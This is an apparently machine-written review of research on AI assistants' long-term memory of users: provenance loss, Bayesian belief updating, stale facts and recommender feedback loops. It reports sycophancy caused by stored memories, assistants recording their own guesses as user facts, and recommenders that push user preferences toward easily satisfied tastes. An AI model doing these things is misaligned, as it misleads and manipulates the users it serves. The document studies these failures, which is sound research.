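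In a small pilot of what happens when guesses go into memory, each model kept profiles of two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the last, and the model dropped only 0.4% of its entries per round. GPT-5.4-nano stayed at about 15 attributes only because it discarded 82% of them each round and wrote new ones.

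These numbers are only illustrative because they come from two users. The prompt also told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so growth is unsurprising. More worryingly, the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one profile after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

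### What ChatGPT saved about real people

The ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues collected look much better, since the researchers describe 84% as directly grounded in what the user said.

The 84% is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the text the researchers compared it with. That text included memories ChatGPT had written earlier, so a guess it repeated could count as grounded. When the researchers compared memories only with the user's messages from the same conversation, the figure was 63%. Some of the difference must come from things users had said in earlier conversations, but shared wording can't show how much.

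A second test is a better guide. GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. Some of the "unsupported" ratings were wrong because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded, such as a CV with the user's name on it.

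By this measure, about 9% of ChatGPT's memories went beyond the evidence, compared with about 42% of the claims in MirageBench. Both figures can be right because the tasks differed. Dash and colleagues studied notes that ChatGPT chose to save. It saved one for only about one in eleven of the users' messages, so it could pass over anything unclear. The users had also told it a great deal, since each had held at least 100 conversations. The models in MirageBench had to write at length about a person they knew only three facts about, and each detail they invented counted as a claim.

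An assistant that keeps guesses out of its saved notes can still end up remembering them as facts if its memory also draws on its replies. ChatGPT now writes its profile of a user from past chats, which include its own replies as well as the user's messages. If the system doesn't distinguish between the two, a guess in a recommendation letter that the user mentored junior colleagues could be recorded as a fact about the user's career. The memories in Dash and colleagues' study were individually saved notes, so they can't show how often this happens.

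### How somebody else's claim becomes the user's word

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of mistake and called it authority collapse. It happens when consolidation keeps a claim but drops the record of who made it, so that a guess or a third party's remark later reads as the user's own statement.

They turned 50 simulated customer-service conversations into 350 pairs. Both versions in a pair contain the same claim, but the user makes it in only one. In one pair, a user asks an airline's assistant about cancellations. In the first version, she adds that her home city is Asterhaven. In the second, the policy lookup returns a line saying that, according to a third-party report, her home city is Asterhaven. The assistant can save the note "The user's home city is Asterhaven" after either version. A later task requires the city, and the assistant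 should use the note only if the claim came from her. In other pairs, the assistant suggests a standing choice that the user never accepts, or a tool reports an option that the user never selects.

Zhan and colleagues tested seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing systems such as Mem0, LangMem and Letta. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model recorded at least one unconfirmed claim as if it were a fact about the user or a decision she had made. The remaining combination avoided the mistake only because it saved none of the unconfirmed claims.

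On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unconfirmed claims, saved 8.2% with a sign of where they came from, and saved 17.8% without one. More than two thirds of the unconfirmed claims they saved had therefore lost their source. Leaving claims out prevented most of the mistakes, but it is a poor safeguard because the models also left out 38.5% of the claims that users had made themselves.

When the researchers marked the claim and told the models to save it, the share saved without its source rose to 55.8%. That share fell to 9.9% when the researchers also told the models to record who had said it, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. Even then, about one in eight of the claims the models saved lost its source.

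The researchers then gave the models a finished note and the later task, and counted how often the models acted on the claim, both when they should have and when they shouldn't have.

| What the model received | Acted when it should not | Acted when it should |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim worded with its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
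| The claim and a separate source label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim worded with its source, and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the two rates were almost equal because the two notes were identical. No model could tell identical notes apart, so a system that loses the source when it saves a memory can't make up for this by reasoning better later. The general warning made models act less often in both cases but didn't help them distinguish the two. Wording such as "A third-party report says" gave them the information they needed, but they still acted wrongly 40% of the time. The separate label worked much better, though not for every model. GPT-5.4 mini still acted wrongly in 33.1% of cases when it had the label but no source in the wording.

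The people who built the test supplied these labels. In a real assistant, software would have to produce them, so Zhan and colleagues had a model find the message that best supported each note. A fixed rule then labelled the note according to who sent that message. Only a message from the user could authorise an action, while text from the assistant or a tool could serve as background. Over the whole process from conversation to action, wrongful actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and correct actions went from 139 to 140. Because all the cases come from 50 base conversations, the result is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

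Source labels seem to help more in Zhan and colleagues' study than in Lu and colleagues' HabitusMem, where records with evidence and scope improved answers only slightly. One reason may be that the labels in the first study specify what a memory may be used for, which leaves the model less to interpret. Zhan and colleagues also measured wrongful actions, which a test of answer quality could miss.

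However, a label based on the sender doesn't show whether the user actually said what a note claims. The request for bands like Nirvana came from the user, so "User likes Nirvana" would get the most trusted label even though she never said it. The system must therefore also record whether a note repeats the user's message or draws a conclusion from it. Sun and colleagues recommend marking each entry as stated, inferred from particular evidence, or generated without evidence. The assistant still needs the sender label, because a plainly stated claim may have come from a third party.

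### Whether confidence changes by the right amount

An assistant with perfect records would still have to weigh the evidence in them. Researchers can check how well models do this by comparing their answers with those from Bayes' rule in tasks simple enough to calculate.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models learn a user's preferences while recommending flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one a simulated user preferred. The user has one of 624 possible sets of preferences. A program that starts by treating all of these as equally likely, and then applies Bayes' rule, chose the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved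 only from 45% to 51%, and the small model Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%.

The researchers then trained two versions of each of three small models. One version imitated an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted, and the other imitated the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. Surprisingly, the second version did better. After five rounds, Gemma scored 76% when trained on the Bayesian program and 61% when trained on the perfect assistant. This may be because the early rounds don't provide enough evidence to identify the right flight, so a model that copies perfect answers learns to give answers its evidence doesn't support. The Bayesian-trained Gemma also did better on tasks it had not trained on, scoring 66% against 53% for hotels and 73% against 61% for shopping among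 real products.

In tests with 500 human users, the untrained models predicted people's choices well from the start but did not improve as they saw more choices from each person. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to preferences that most people share, such as wanting a cheaper flight. A model like this could appear to know many users, and satisfy them, without having learned anything about them. It would keep failing someone who will pay extra to leave in the morning. The trained models improved with each choice, though all the models were less accurate than with simulated users, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences.

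Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal activity of the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained by the Bayesian teacher made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, and the version trained by the perfect teacher did so 69% of the time. The researchers then used simple statistical models to read each version's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity, and calculated the best flight from that estimate. These calculated choices matched the Bayesian program's 86% of the time for the Bayesian-trained version and 78% for the other. The version trained on perfect answers therefore contained information about the user that its recommendations did not fully reflect.

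Qiu and colleagues found something similar using only the models' answers. They asked models to rate the user's preferences on a scale, such as how much price mattered, and calculated recommendations from the ratings. These were generally better than the models' direct recommendations. This supports having the model output its beliefs about the user and a separate program apply the threshold.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models the results of coin tosses and asked them to predict the next one. Smaller models changed their estimates too little, while larger ones often became too certain. In a film-rating task, larger models were better at identifying which of four types a viewer belonged to, but this didn't reliably help them predict the viewer's next rating.

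The order of evidence should not affect a conclusion under Bayes' rule, but it affects the conclusions models reach. In the mock trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Such deviations persisted when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games could roughly follow Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs, but did so less well as the interaction went on. Both errors matter for an assistant that gathers evidence over months, in whatever order the user supplies it.

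More recent results are much better for models that can reason at length and run code. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), models without these abilities generally violated Bayes' rule. With reasoning, modern models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. With code as well, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. One test was to identify invented proteins from simulated measurements. An assistant with enough computing power to reason and run code should therefore be able to get the arithmetic right.

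Getting the inputs right is harder. In the protein test, Filbry and colleagues fixed the starting probabilities and the rules that generated the measurements. An assistant has to estimate for itself how likely a pregnant user is to ask about soft cheese, and how far the evidence from that question overlaps with the evidence from last week's question about cots. A bad estimate can make evidence count in the wrong direction, as happened with hedged statements in Singh's memory system.

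## Telling a lasting change from a passing one

An assistant can weigh every piece of evidence correctly and still go wrong if it treats the facts about its user as fixed. It may, for example, keep suggesting vegetarian meals to someone who started eating meat in the spring. An assistant that drops beliefs quickly will avoid this error, but it may then discard a belief supported by years of habit because of one unusual evening.

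### Tracking a fact that can change unseen

Statisticians treat this as the problem of tracking a hidden state. The assistant never observes the user's diet directly. It sees messages that are more likely from a person with one diet than another, and the diet may change between messages. As time passes, the assistant adjusts its confidence to allow for a change it hasn't heard about, and when a message arrives, it updates its belief using Bayes' rule.

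Suppose it is 95% sure that a user is vegetarian, and there is a 1% chance each month that her diet switches, in either direction. After a month with no news, the probability is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.941. She then asks for a steak recipe, a request with probability 0.05 from a vegetarian and 0.3 from anyone else. The new probability is

(0.941 × 0.05) / (0.941 × 0.05 + 0.059 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

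A second, independent request in the same month lowers the probability that she is vegetarian to about 0.31. If she then asks for two vegetarian recipes, each request being three times as likely from a vegetarian as from anyone else, the probability rises back to 0.80.

Many memory systems follow one of two simpler rules. Under last-write-wins, the newest evidence replaces whatever was there. Under never-overwrite, the first entry stays.

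| After | Tracking | Last-write-wins | Never-overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month with no news | 94% vegetarian | Vegetarian | Vegetarian |
| One steak request | 73% | Eats meat | Vegetarian |
| A second, independent one | 31% | Eats meat | Vegetarian |
| Two vegetarian requests | 80% | Vegetarian | Vegetarian |

Under a last-write-wins rule, an assistant changes its belief about the user as soon as it sees conflicting evidence, and changes it back just as easily. If it never overwrites a belief, it will be right about a user who had a temporary lapse but permanently wrong about one who changed.

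The calculation works only if the two steak requests are independent. If both are for the same dinner party, they count as one and the belief should stay at 73%. If the assistant also knows that the guests eat meat, even the first request is weak evidence against the belief. If a vegetarian host were two thirds as likely as anyone else to ask for steak, that request would lower the belief only to 91%. This is a reason to store the occasion with the evidence, as HabitusMem does with its scope labels.

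An old belief should take less evidence to overturn than a recent one, even if nothing has contradicted it in the meantime. After a year without any sign of what she eats, the assistant should be only 85% sure of its belief about her diet, and a single request for steak would then lower that to 49%.

Last-write-wins does well when users state their changes outright. *TEPA* (2026) reports that the rule got 89.0% of answers right in a test where the latest fact was stated explicitly, compared with 58.3% for a store that only added entries. But replacing old facts and recognizing that some facts hold only under certain conditions seem to be separate skills. Among six existing memory systems in *EMIR²* (2026), LangMem scored highest on facts that had changed over time, at 49.7%, and lowest on conflicts that depended on conditions, at 15.6%. MemOS scored 37.9% on the first and 84.5% on the second.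 In *EvalMem* (2026), questions about changes that were later reversed were the hardest group, with 47.3% answered correctly.

### Separating a mood from a taste

In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), Yehuda Koren analysed more than 100 million film ratings that Netflix customers had given over about six years. Giving old ratings less weight to account for changing tastes made his predictions worse, and the more he discounted old ratings, the worse the predictions became. Discounting loses a good deal of information about what a person still likes.

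He modelled time instead. In his system, a person's tendency to rate generously or harshly on day t has three parts:

b(t) = b + α × dev(t) + d(t)

Here b is the person's lasting level, α × dev(t) is a slow drift over the years, and d(t) is an offset for a single day. Koren modeled people's tastes in films similarly. The daily offset absorbs the effects of a bad mood, or of a relative using the account, which would otherwise distort the estimate of lasting taste, though it is useless for predicting any future day. Koren's predictions became more accurate once the model could separate these daily effects from lasting taste. An assistant that recorded tonight's sixty-dollar snack order as an offset could keep the order in its history without changing its estimate that the user usually spends forty dollars.

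Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, apply a related idea to conversation. Their system, PAMU, scores each turn for tone, emotion, length, information density and formality, and keeps two running averages of each. One is the plain average of the last W turns. The other is an exponential moving average, which takes β times its previous value plus 1 − β times the newest score, so it moves slowly when β is close to 1. PAMU uses a weighted mix of the two to set the style of the next reply. It also divides the gap between them by a measure of how much they normally vary, and treats the result as a sign that the user has changed. If the result exceeds a set threshold, PAMU can rewrite the instructions or the memory.

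In their example, a user asks for something short and funny, then says she has a serious task and wants an explanation of quantum computing. The length scores over five turns are 0.18, 0.16, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.69. With a two-turn window and β = 0.8 (values chosen here for illustration), the gap between the averages is 0.01 at the second turn, 0.07 at the third and 0.25 at the fourth, so the change is easy to see.

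It is less clear that her preferences changed. She may always like short jokes and long explanations, in which case only the task changed. The gap between a fast average and a slow one shows that something has changed, but only later conversations can show whether the change lasts. PAMU also measures length and density from the assistant's replies, so part of what it records as the user's preference is the assistant's earlier behaviour.

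Adding PAMU to existing memory systems improved their answers. With the memory system A-Mem and a small Llama model, the score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 17.6 to 23.2 on questions about time. But those questions test recall of dated events, not whether the system can tell a change in the user's tastes from a change of task.

### Changes that nobody announces

An assistant can tell from a calendar that a holiday has ended, but not that its user has signed a new lease or broken a leg. OpenAI's time-dependent questions test the first kind of change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tests the second, using 400 scenarios that human experts checked. In each scenario, a later remark makes a belief based on an earlier one untenable without denying it, and the two remarks sit among unrelated conversations totalling up to 150,000 tokens.

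In half the scenarios, called "co-referential", both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, called "propagated", a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later asks how to recover from a broken leg, without mentioning cycling.

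Chao and colleagues put three questions to each system:

1. Does the user still cycle to work? This tests whether the system can recognise that a belief is out of date.
2. Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike? A good answer rejects the premise.
3. Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? The question mentions neither the bike nor the leg, so the system has to apply the change unprompted.

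The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. On co-referential changes, it recognised that a belief was outdated 92% of the time when asked directly, but rejected only 30% of questions that assumed the belief still held. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall, and *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the project's code page, also reports 28.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The scenarios also show how hard it is to say what counts as a lasting change. A leg heals, so the assistant should set aside its belief about the user's cycling for a few months rather than delete it. In another scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The assistant is expected to conclude that the user has left Portland, though a fortnight in Arizona would explain the scorpion equally well. Each scenario contains a single change, so *STALE* can't test whether a system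 restores a belief when the old situation returns. In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to tests of implicit preferences, arguing that many signals in real conversations are situational.

### Why the old fact wins

A memory system can find the new remark and still answer wrongly. Chao and colleagues measured this in LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. On the commute-style questions, its search returned the new evidence 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers given with that evidence retrieved were still wrong. On questions with a false premise, 99% were wrong.

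Part of the problem arises when LightMem saves the new remark. In 60.5% of cases, the outdated memory was among the three entries it retrieved for comparison, but it marked only 3.3% of those outdated memories for an update. When it didn't, both versions stayed in the store with nothing to show which was current.

The wording of the question also favors the old memory, because a question about cycling resembles a memory about cycling much more than it resembles a remark about a leg. When Chao and colleagues asked directly about the old belief, the outdated memory came first in LightMem's search results 88.2% of the time and the new one 5.2%. Standard keyword search showed the same weakness in *HorizonBench*, where it found the conversation about the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with the 22.1% expected from picking conversation turns at random.

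An answer can also rest on an outdated belief without mentioning it. A list of weekend ideas may assume that the user still lives in Seattle without naming the city. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, had GPT-5.5 check draft answers for outdated assumptions. It caught all of them when the question stated the false premise, but only 38% when the question was open-ended. Their remedy was to have the checker list what has changed in the user's life, then test whether the draft fits each change.

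### Deciding when the news arrives

CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built, resolves conflicts between old and new information when it saves a memory. After each new session, the system extracts possible changes and looks for older beliefs they might affect. It searches related areas of life as well as the one mentioned, so if the user reports an injury, it also checks beliefs about exercise and commuting. A language model then decides whether to keep each old belief, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. When the user asks a question, CUPMEM answers from the active beliefs, treats stale ones as history, and rejects premises that depend on them.

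Built on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% by itself, CUPMEM scored 68.0%. The gains were uneven.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same attribute | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on change | CUPMEM, same attribute | CUPMEM, knock-on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the outdated belief | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Rejects a false premise | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Applies the change unprompted | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

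CUPMEM is much better at refusing false premises but worse at using the new fact in ordinary advice, perhaps because it ran on a far weaker model. It also depends on a fixed list of life areas, so it may miss a change that fits none of them.

Stronger models have since raised the scores. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran CUPMEM with a larger Qwen model on 60 of the knock-on scenarios. It scored 80.6%, against 30% to 33% for simpler methods, but used about two million tokens per scenario, roughly nine times as many as those methods. Their own system, which rechecks old memories when an agent returns to a task, scored 88.8% on knock-on changes with Gemini 3 Flash. They recast the scenarios as an agent rejoining a team, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the originals. On the full set of 400 scenarios, Sun and He found that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% from search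 results alone and 73.6% when their checker corrected its drafts.

A system can raise its score on this kind of test by concluding too readily that people have changed, because every scenario contains a change. Sun and He therefore also tested their checkers on cases where nothing had changed. An earlier version caught 97.5% of real changes but wrongly declared beliefs outdated in 5% to 58% of the unchanged cases, depending on the type of case. The final version cut those false alarms to 0% to 5%, but it caught fewer real changes, 87.5%.

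It still interfered too often by adding a question for the user when it was unsure. As a result, it rewrote 80% of the answers that needed no correction. A version that never asked questions rewrote only 3% of those answers and scored 72.3% on the main test, barely below the full system. Most of the questions therefore took up the user's attention and gained almost nothing.

### Months of changes

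Real users change more than once. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, presented Memora in April 2026, a test built from the simulated lives of ten professionals. Over three months, each has about 2,000 conversations, which add, alter or delete about 1,170 pieces of information. Most tests give full marks to an answer that includes the right facts, even if it uses outdated ones too. Memora's score subtracts a penalty:

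score = max(0, M − λ(1 − F))

M is the share of required facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all the facts checked that are outdated. If an answer should include three current facts and leave out one outdated fact, λ is 1/4, and an answer that includes all four facts scores 0.75.

The average penalty for the six memory systems tested grew from 18.2 points out of a possible 300 after a week of conversations to 29.5 after three months, because the systems had accumulated more old material to misuse. The penalty shrank for models that read the conversations directly, but only because the longer histories exceeded what they could read, so they lost current and outdated facts alike. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 faulty recommendations by hand and found that 16 came from an outdated memory. In one, the system suggested a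 historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

*HorizonBench*, also first published in April 2026, has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 28.5% on a sample of 200 questions with the full history and 27.0% with only the relevant conversations, so a shorter history didn't help. To make the questions hard, the researchers kept only those that five models, including some of the 25 tested, all got wrong without the history.

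To make the simulation realistic, the researchers also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an event they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those changes may have occurred because people's ratings ordinarily vary when they rate the same thing twice.

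If two to five of six preferences change after 17.5% of life events, the chance that a given preference changes after an event is about 6% to 15%, so an assistant that rewrote a preference after every big event would usually be wrong. Suppose the vegetarian in the earlier example has just moved in with a new partner, and the assistant puts the chance that her diet has changed at 10% instead of 1%. The move alone would lower its belief that she is vegetarian only to 86%. Her first steak request would then lower it to about 51%, rather than the 73% in the earlier example.

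### What a stated-only rule misses

An assistant that changes a belief only when the user says it has changed will miss every change she doesn't announce. It would miss the change in all 400 scenarios in *STALE*, because Chao and colleagues excluded any remark that openly withdrew the old belief. The assistant could still record that she is setting up utilities in Portland, because she said so. But it would leave that entry beside "lives in Seattle" and rely on the model to reconcile the two when it answers, which LightMem often failed to do.

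A better, looser version of the rule lets indirect evidence weaken a stated belief but lets only the user supply the replacement. CUPMEM's "unknown" status is similar. After the remark about utilities, the assistant would stop assuming Seattle without yet assuming Portland. When the city matters, it can ask her. Her answer should help, since a sentence stating what had changed raised the accuracy of both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in *HorizonBench*.

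Models may need prompting to ask, however. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicting memories with no way to settle which is right. They were better at noticing the conflict than at expressing suitable doubt or asking the user to clarify. Asking after every life event would be a poor remedy, because few of them change what people want. If a user has just had a baby, the assistant could wait until she asks for ideas for Saturday night, then check whether late concerts still suit her.

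## Does the assistant create the preferences it records?

An assistant can change its user's behaviour. If it books quiet restaurants for her for a year, it will have a record of a year of quiet dinners, whether or not she has come to prefer them. Her choices are evidence of what she wants only to the extent that she could have chosen something else, and the assistant partly controls her options.

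### How a guess produces its own evidence

The process is a loop:

1. From one remark about a good pasta dinner, the assistant guesses that the user prefers Italian food.
2. When she next asks where to eat, four of its five suggestions are Italian.
3. She picks an Italian restaurant, as most people would from that list.
4. The assistant counts her choice as fresh evidence for its guess, so the next list is no more varied.

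Suppose a user who prefers Italian food is three times as likely to pick any given Italian restaurant as any given other one, and a user without that preference picks at random. On a varied list, with one Italian restaurant out of five, the first user picks Italian with probability 3/(3 + 4), or 0.43, and the second with probability 0.2. An Italian choice therefore multiplies the odds that the user prefers Italian food by 2.14. On the narrowed list, with four Italian restaurants out of five, the probabilities are 12/13 (0.92) and 0.8, so the same choice multiplies the odds by only 1.15.

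The table shows how sure the assistant becomes if it starts at 50% and always offers the narrowed list. In one column it treats each choice as if it came from a varied list, and in the other it accounts for the options it offered.

| After | Ignoring the list | Allowing for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Five Italian choices | 98% | 67% |
| Then one choice of the other restaurant | 97% | 44% |

Suppose four of the five restaurants an assistant suggests each time are Italian, and the user picks an Italian one five times in a row. An assistant that ignores the makeup of the list becomes almost certain that she prefers Italian food, although about a third of people with no preference would make the same five choices. It also misses the best evidence it gets, which is when she passes over four Italian restaurants for the only alternative. That choice is strong evidence against the preference and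 should outweigh all five earlier ones. If all five suggestions were Italian, her choice would not be evidence either way.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make this correction in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* by predicting each choice from both the user's preferences and the list they were shown. An assistant can do the same only if it keeps a record of what it offered. Many assistants make the problem worse by offering a single plan instead of a list. A user who accepts a weekend plan that includes an Italian dinner has shown only that she didn't mind the dinner enough to object.

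People use the word "drift" for three different results of this sort of influence. The user model can become less accurate even though the user hasn't changed. The user can come to match the model by acquiring the tastes recorded in it. Or the assistant's answers can shift towards the opinions it has on file, even if neither the file nor the user changes. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

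### When the model moves and the user does not

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user chose one item, based on an imperfect idea of what they would enjoy and the item's rank in a list of recommendations. The study compared four common kinds of recommender with one that suggested items at random and an ideal one based on exactly what each user would enjoy.

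One study of recommender systems paired each user with the user the system rated most similar, and measured the overlap in what the two had consumed. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. When the recommenders learned from users' choices only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they learned again at every step from choices that their earlier recommendations had influenced, the overlap kept growing past the ideal without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. The users who lost the most enjoyment had generally become the most like the users they were paired with.

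Users' tastes were fixed in this simulation, so the whole effect came from the system treating choices it had influenced as evidence of their preferences. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the choices to account for the recommender's influence could make users better off and their behaviour less uniform. They advise companies to log what the recommender was doing alongside what users did.

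Language-model assistants could drift in the same way, since Chen and colleagues' agents stored their own suggestions as facts, and contradiction by the user never led the models in Sun and colleagues' pilot to withdraw a guess. Neither study traced the full loop, in which a false belief narrows what the assistant offers and the narrower offers strengthen the belief. There is therefore good evidence that assistants form false beliefs, but the claim that those beliefs then strengthen themselves still rests mainly on simulation and arithmetic.

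### When the user moves towards the model

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose interests do change. Each user has a level of interest, μ, in every item and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). For a typical item, a click raises μ by at most 0.01, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same amount. If μ starts at 0 and each response moves it by 0.01, the user clicks half the time at first, 73% of the time once clicks outnumber refusals by 100, and 95% of the time once they outnumber refusals by 300.

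Jiang and colleagues proved that under these rules, interest in any item that the system keeps showing forever will go to one extreme or the other. Five simulated recommenders differed only in how fast this happened. A system that was given users' exact interests narrowed them faster than systems that had to learn by trial and error, and random suggestions narrowed them slowest. A steady supply of new items helped, because the system then didn't have to keep showing the same ones forever. But this result depends on the assumption that each click makes a person want more. If the simulated people got bored instead, their interests would not become extreme in this way.

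Carroll and colleagues tried to replace such assumptions with something learned from data. They train a model on records of what people were offered and what they chose, so that it can estimate each person's current preferences. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they have the model estimate a user's preferences, generate the list that the new recommender would show, simulate the user's choice, add it to the history and repeat. They then compare the preferences at each step with those the person would have had under some harmless alternative, such as random suggestions. The size of the induced shift is

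D = Σ E[x·u − x·u₀]

where x describes the item chosen, u is the person's preferences under the new recommender, u₀ is their preferences under the alternative, and the products measure how much the person values the item. If someone ends up choosing videos worth 0.9 to her now that would otherwise have been worth 0.4, each one adds 0.5 to D.

Researchers tested the method on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed everyone's preferences to the same point, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others and spreading those tastes increases engagement. A recommender that considered only the user's next choice did this less. The long-term system scored 35% worse on the measure than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a version penalised for shifting preferences. The researchers add that no one had yet measured how much recommenders influence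 preferences in practice.

Evidence from real platforms is mixed, and the effects are mostly smaller than you might expect from the simulations. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens in which both the recommendations and people's choices narrowed over time. They also cite a study of Facebook in which people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers.

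Two later studies of YouTube, both published in PNAS, come closer to separating the algorithm's effect from the viewer's. In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts that copied real people's viewing histories. Some accounts then kept copying the person, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest for those that had copied the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations also became moderate within about 30 videos. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a purpose-built site with real YouTube videos. Slanting the recommendations politically had little effect on people's opinions about policy.

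These results don't refute the simulations, because a simulation shows what would happen over thousands of steps if people responded in a certain way. The YouTube experiments show how a particular system and its viewers behaved in a world where people also search, talk to friends and hold views they formed years ago. The automated accounts had no opinions to change, so the 2024 study tested what YouTube offers, not whether viewers come to want it. The 2025 experiments did test whether people's opinions changed, but only after brief exposure and on political questions where many people's views are firm.

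A personal assistant could have more influence than a video site because it advises on things people have barely thought about, such as which insurance excess to choose or how formal an email should be, and it may be the only adviser they consult. It could also have less influence, because people often use it for a specific task. Evidence on assistants with memory is scarce. Most participants in Kirk and colleagues' study said their preferences about AI had not changed in 22 months, but people may not notice gradual changes in themselves. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that assistants can reflect users' political views back to them, but left open whether this changes those views over time.

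### When answers bend towards recorded opinions

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user whose beliefs it should correct or qualify. Researchers call this memory-induced sycophancy when the pressure to agree comes from stored information rather than the current message. It is the best measured of the three kinds of drift.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tests for a failure in which a model defers to the user because of stored beliefs or attributes that have nothing to do with the question. Each of the 200 test cases pairs a neutral question with 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. Another model scores the reply from 1 to 5 for how far the memories improperly influenced it, and a score of 3 or more is a failure. The researchers collected three replies to each question and counted the case as failed if any of them failed. Failure rates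 across 18 models ranged from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 100%, with a median of 97.8%.

Those figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong, because a search program generated many variations of each case and pursued the ones that made models fail. Counting the worst of three replies also raises the rate. On a single reply, GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the time and Grok-4, the worst, failed 99% of the time. In 78% of 50 examples, the scoring model agreed with a human annotator on whether a reply had failed.

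The controls are more informative. When Pulipaka and colleagues removed the memories from five of the models, the average failure rate fell to about 30%. When they gave models a different invented user's memories, failure rates on a smaller sample ranged from 6% to 42%. So most of the failures came from what the memories said about the user, even if the cases were unusually hard.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) defines the failure more broadly, as relying on a memory when the assistant should follow current evidence or the requirements of the task. This includes using a preference that is out of date or doesn't apply. For example, the assistant should not name a city as a country's capital because the user is fond of it, cut the detail from a team report because she likes concise writing, or rank her favourite laptop above one with better specifications. Two further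 tasks test whether the assistant can find the user's latest preference and use it when the user wants a personal answer.

They tested seven memory systems with two models. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash without memory was right 74.3% of the time and gave the answer suggested by the user's past remarks 18.7% of the time. With the memory systems, it was right 56.3% to 63.4% of the time and gave the suggested answer 32.0% to 42.7% of the time. The small model Qwen3-8B did worse on both measures, and memory also made it less accurate and more likely to give the suggested answer.

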